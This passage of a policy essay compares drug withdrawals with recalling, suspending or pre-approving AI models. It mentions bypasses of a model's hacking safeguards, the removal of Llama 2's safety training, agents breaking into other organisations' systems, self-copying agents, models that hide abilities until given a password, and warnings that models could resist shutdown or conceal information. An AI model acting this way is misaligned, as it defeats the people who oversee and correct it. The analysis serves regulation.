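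High reporting thresholds are useful because a regulator would learn very little from receiving every odd chatbot reply. Unauthorised access to someone else's computer is much more clear-cut, and a rule could require companies to tell the owner promptly even if nobody was hurt. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Australia plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

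### Rollbacks, suspensions and shelved releases

OpenAI took about a week to reverse the GPT-4o update. For withdrawn drugs launched after 1960, the median time from the first report of harm to withdrawal was three years. This comparison makes AI look better than it should, because the fault in GPT-4o was obvious and OpenAI had the previous version ready to replace it.

OpenAI has also stopped work before release. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reported that in September 2026 the company held back a version of its Astra model that had failed safety evaluations. For its most capable models, it also paused training and evaluation involving tools such as web browsers. These decisions were costly but voluntary, and OpenAI will decide when its safeguards are good enough to resume.

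Regulators have ordered suspensions when they already had the legal power to do so. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. The authority acted on privacy and child protection grounds, not because of the harms that safety tests cover.

On October 2, 2023, a self-driving car run by Cruise hit and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits over physical safety 22 days later. One of its stated reasons was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Uber suspended its own self-driving tests immediately after a fatal crash in 2018. Companies can act faster than regulators, but California could suspend the permits without Cruise's agreement.

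## Whether withdrawal can protect against irreversible harm from AI

Suspending Cruise's permits could protect other pedestrians but could not help the one its car had already dragged. Withdrawing a drug has the same limit, because it prevents a harm only if people notice the danger and act before the harm becomes permanent.

### One deadline per patient or one for everybody

Drug injuries are often irreversible for the patient, but because people are injured at different times, a late withdrawal still protects those who have not yet been harmed. If a drug permanently injures ten people a week and regulators withdraw it two weeks late, 20 more people are injured, but the withdrawal prevents the injuries that would have followed.

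Harm to a whole population can have a single deadline for stopping it, and human extinction is the extreme case. Suppose an AI agent releases a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It starts on ten machines, the number doubles every week, and security teams can clean up at most 10,000. After nine weeks, about 5,000 machines are infected and the teams can still cope, but two weeks later about 20,000 are infected and they have lost control.

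Some permanent changes would be much milder. Abraham and colleagues call the rise in deepfake incidents irreversible, whereas they found ups and downs for self-driving cars. Their data can show that the rate of deepfake incidents rose and has not come back down, but they can't show that it never will.

### What drug withdrawal relies on

Withdrawal works best when early victims are visible, someone can trace the harm to the product, users can end their exposure, the harm doesn't spread by itself, and an authority is willing to act. Each of these conditions has been missing at least once in medicine. Some daughters of women who took DES developed cancer about 20 years later. Doctors couldn't tell which heart attacks rofecoxib had caused. Patients with a faulty artificial hip needed surgery to remove it. OxyContin fed an illegal market that outlasted the original tablet. French regulators left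 benfluorex on sale for 12 years after the related drug fenfluramine was withdrawn.

One way to rank the medical cases is by how long new harm kept appearing after sales of the product ended.

| Product | New harm among people already exposed |
|---|---|
| RotaShield | About three weeks |
| Thalidomide | Up to about eight months, until the last exposed babies were born |
| ASR hip | Years, as more implants failed |
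| DES | Decades |
| OxyContin (original tablet) | Deaths kept rising as some users moved to heroin |

The order has little to do with how severe the injuries were. Thalidomide's injuries are permanent, but withdrawing the drug stopped new ones within a year because it doesn't stay in the body or pass from one person to another.

The next table applies the same requirements to AI.

| Requirement | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Autonomous agent |
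|---|---|---|---|
| Visible early victims | Often | Less often, because the maker has no logs | Only if someone checks what the agent did |
| Traceable cause | Usually, from the logs | Difficult | Usually, if a known company runs it |
| Exposure can end | Within hours | No | Yes, unless copies run elsewhere |
| No spread by itself | Yes, though its output can spread | Users can copy it freely | Not guaranteed |
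| Authority able to act | Yes | Only against new releases | Depends on who runs it |

### Switching off a hosted model

A hosted model runs on its maker's computers, so the maker can cut everyone off at once. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, three days after launching them. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals after learning that Amazon researchers could bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, and Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

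A government can therefore get a hosted model withdrawn quickly, based on a demonstration rather than a count of victims. But this withdrawal may not have made anyone safer. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other companies' models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if it was right, a hacker needed only to switch models. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* reported that the company also objected to recalling models over a single narrow bypass, saying this would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to every company.

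Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic had added a filter without changing the underlying model, and said the filter blocked the bypass in more than 99% of tests. That is good protection against a single attempt, but less so against an attacker who keeps trying. If 100 variations each had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 63%.

Switching off a model also can't retrieve what it has already produced, such as working attack code, and nobody will switch it off until they notice a problem. In the Medicare breach, 89 days passed before the agency took its portal offline. A response that slow can't prevent a harm that becomes permanent within a month.

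### Recalling a model that people have downloaded

In 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poisonous chemical used in antifreeze. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, describes how the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve it. More than 100 people died, but the inspectors recovered the remaining 234 gallons. A recall would offer less protection against an open-weight model, because one overlooked copy can be duplicated a million times, whereas an overlooked bottle could have poisoned only a few more people.

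The maker of such a model can take it off its website and publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Users can also remove a model's safety protections. *Certified Safe* cites a study in which researchers efficiently undid the safety training of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta.

Open-weight models also limit what withdrawing a hosted model can achieve. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous ability, a government may therefore have about four months before anyone can download a model with a similar ability. The average covers general performance, so a particular ability could spread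 sooner or much later.

A withdrawal ordered by one country has a similar limit. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In June, critics of the Fable 5 order complained that it had given Chinese open-source developers time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The shutdown lasted less than three weeks, so it can't have given them much time.

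Tang Jie, who founded the Chinese AI company Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technical barriers, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The best argument for his view is that defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, and no single government can cut off their access. This is persuasive for software flaws that programmers can fix in days, but much less so where defence is slower than attack. For example, if a model helped someone make a new pathogen, giving everyone else the model would not quickly produce a vaccine.

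### Stopping an agent

An agent that runs only on its maker's computers is as easy to switch off as any other hosted model, but someone still has to do it in time. By the time OpenAI established that its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face attack, the attack had been over for a week.

Automated systems can do damage faster still. *Certified Safe* mentions a 2010 episode in which trading programs briefly wiped about $1 trillion off American share values. Prices recovered, but no regulator could have investigated and stepped in within minutes, so only an automatic safeguard is fast enough for that kind of failure.

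An agent that copied itself to computers outside its maker's control would be as hard to recall as an open-weight model, and it might also be hard to detect. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic warns in its draft share prospectus that its models could "resist shutdown" and "conceal or manipulate information". Companies list remote risks in such documents, so the warning is not evidence that this has happened in ordinary use. Drug regulators never face this kind of concealment, because a drug can't falsify a patient's records, even if doctors misread the illness it causes.

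### Four years and seven weeks

In Downing's study, drugs that later needed a safety action received it a median of 4.2 years after approval. Leading AI models replace one another much faster. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model on Epoch's index has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for roughly a year before that. OpenAI's o1 has had the longest lead since then, at a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If every lead lasted seven weeks, about 31 models would take the lead in 4.2 years.

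An AI model can stay in use after a more capable one is released. For example, when Fable 5's new filter blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. An old model can therefore keep causing harm, and researchers can keep studying it. But by the time researchers find a flaw, companies may have built several newer models that share it.

AI harms may also surface sooner than drug harms, because millions of people can start using a model within days. However, the little evidence on delays suggests that reporting can be slow. Abraham and colleagues found that self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported in the sources they studied, more than three times as long as the typical stay at the top of the index. A few very late reports may have raised that average considerably, and the company involved will often know about an incident before it is reported.

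### Whether there would be a second chance

Medicine has learned largely from its disasters. The poisonings of 1937 and the thalidomide births each led to a stricter drug law. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people could not learn this way from an AI far more capable than they are, because its first serious failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. They say engineers could practise on weaker systems, but their methods would have to work the first time on a system able to defeat them. Toby Ord argues more generally in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity can't manage risks to its own survival by trial and error.

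The argument is sound for failures of that kind, even if they are unlikely. It doesn't show how likely they are, and Bommasani and colleagues note that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm. The argument doesn't apply to failures that people can survive and correct, such as bad medical advice or most computer break-ins.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect people to have time to make corrections. They argue that AI changes the world only as organisations adopt it, which takes decades, and that people are slowest to adopt it where mistakes are most dangerous. They favour resilience, meaning defences that limit damage whatever its source, such as better software security. OpenAI similarly argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that gradual deployment lets society adapt while the company learns from real use. Unlike withdrawal,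 resilience can also protect people from open-weight models and models made abroad.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a good answer to this, which is that a hundred harmless failures in weak systems may teach engineers little about a much stronger one, especially if it can tell when someone is testing it. The incidents of 2026 also count against the argument about slow adoption, because OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems during training and testing, before any customer had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the victims recovered and OpenAI paused some of its work, so people got a warning and responded to it.

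Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how often a recoverable failure would come before an irreversible one. Suppose each of the 31 leading models in the earlier calculation had a 0.5% chance of causing an irreversible disaster:

| Share of disasters that a smaller failure would lead people to prevent | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Half | 7% |
| Nine in ten | 1.5% |

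Nobody has measured either number. But withdrawal and gradual deployment can prevent only disasters that give some warning, which is the main reason to consider stopping a dangerous model before release.

### Approval before release

The legal argument for acting early, as Common Dreams makes it, is that insurance and compensation funds assume someone can pay for a harm afterwards, and nobody could pay for a catastrophe on that scale. Several prominent AI researchers and executives also want some form of prior approval. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has proposed a system like the FDA's, according to *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with releases "blocked or reversed" if a model fails its tests. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would begin with voluntary reviews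 of up to 30 days by a body that AI companies fund. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States.

*Certified Safe* sets out a stricter system that starts before training. A company planning to use more than a set amount of computing power would first need permission. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would propose an experiment for each. The company would run the experiments, and the regulator would repeat a sample of them, preferably without revealing which ones in advance. The regulator could later suspend or revoke the licence, which would state how the company could use the model. Starting this early would give the regulator some control over accidents and theft during development, which a check at release would miss.

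The proposal acknowledges that nobody has a complete list of requirements that would make a model safe, or reliable experiments to show that a model meets each one. It also acknowledges that companies could cheat. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road, and researchers have shown that a model can hide its abilities until it receives a password. A company might also secretly use an unapproved model for its own work.

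*Certified Safe* draws some of these concerns from *An FDA for AI?* by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell. They ask whether a regulator could trust companies' test results, and whether there might be too many companies to supervise. They also see a benefit, since companies would test more if a regulator demanded stronger evidence than the companies would demand of themselves.

*Certified Safe* considers the number of companies a minor problem because training a leading model cost more than $100 million in 2024. But it cites a forecast that the cost of matching the abilities its threshold was meant to cover would fall from over $150 million to $1 million by 2028, and below $100,000 before 2030. If the forecast is roughly right, a regulator could check the first model with a dangerous ability but would struggle to check all the later ones.

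Former White House adviser Dean Ball argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that AI's risks are too varied for one licensing body, and that the industry and its opponents would both put political pressure on it. *What Should Be Done*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that President Trump's June executive order, which set up a supposedly voluntary testing programme, in effect created compulsory licensing with requirements that nobody knew. Ball sees the withdrawal of Fable 5 as confirmation of this. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* treats that withdrawal as a recall for which the government had no plan. These are strong objections to what happened in June, but published requirements would answer much of the complaint. Ball's objection about the variety of risks is harder to answer, though a regulator could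 reduce the problem by testing only for a few extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and leaving other harms to ordinary monitoring.

Approval would also take time. The FDA's median review of a new drug took 11 months in 2022, according to *Certified Safe*, long enough for the lead on Epoch's index to change about seven times. Hassabis's 30 days would be much less disruptive, but a month of testing can reveal only what testers think to look for and can provoke in that time. Such short testing is better suited to finding dangerous abilities than harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot. Relying on approval alone would also be risky, since most of the harmful drugs in the earlier cases had passed the tests that regulators then required.

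The case for requiring approval before release is strongest for open-weight models. If a regulator wrongly approves a hosted model, the maker can still switch it off, but nobody can reverse the release of an open-weight one. Hassabis wants his rules to cover open and foreign models too, but TechCentral points out that he doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers comply. Even an American law might come late. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that Congress can take several years to act, and open-weight models are only about four months behind the leading models.
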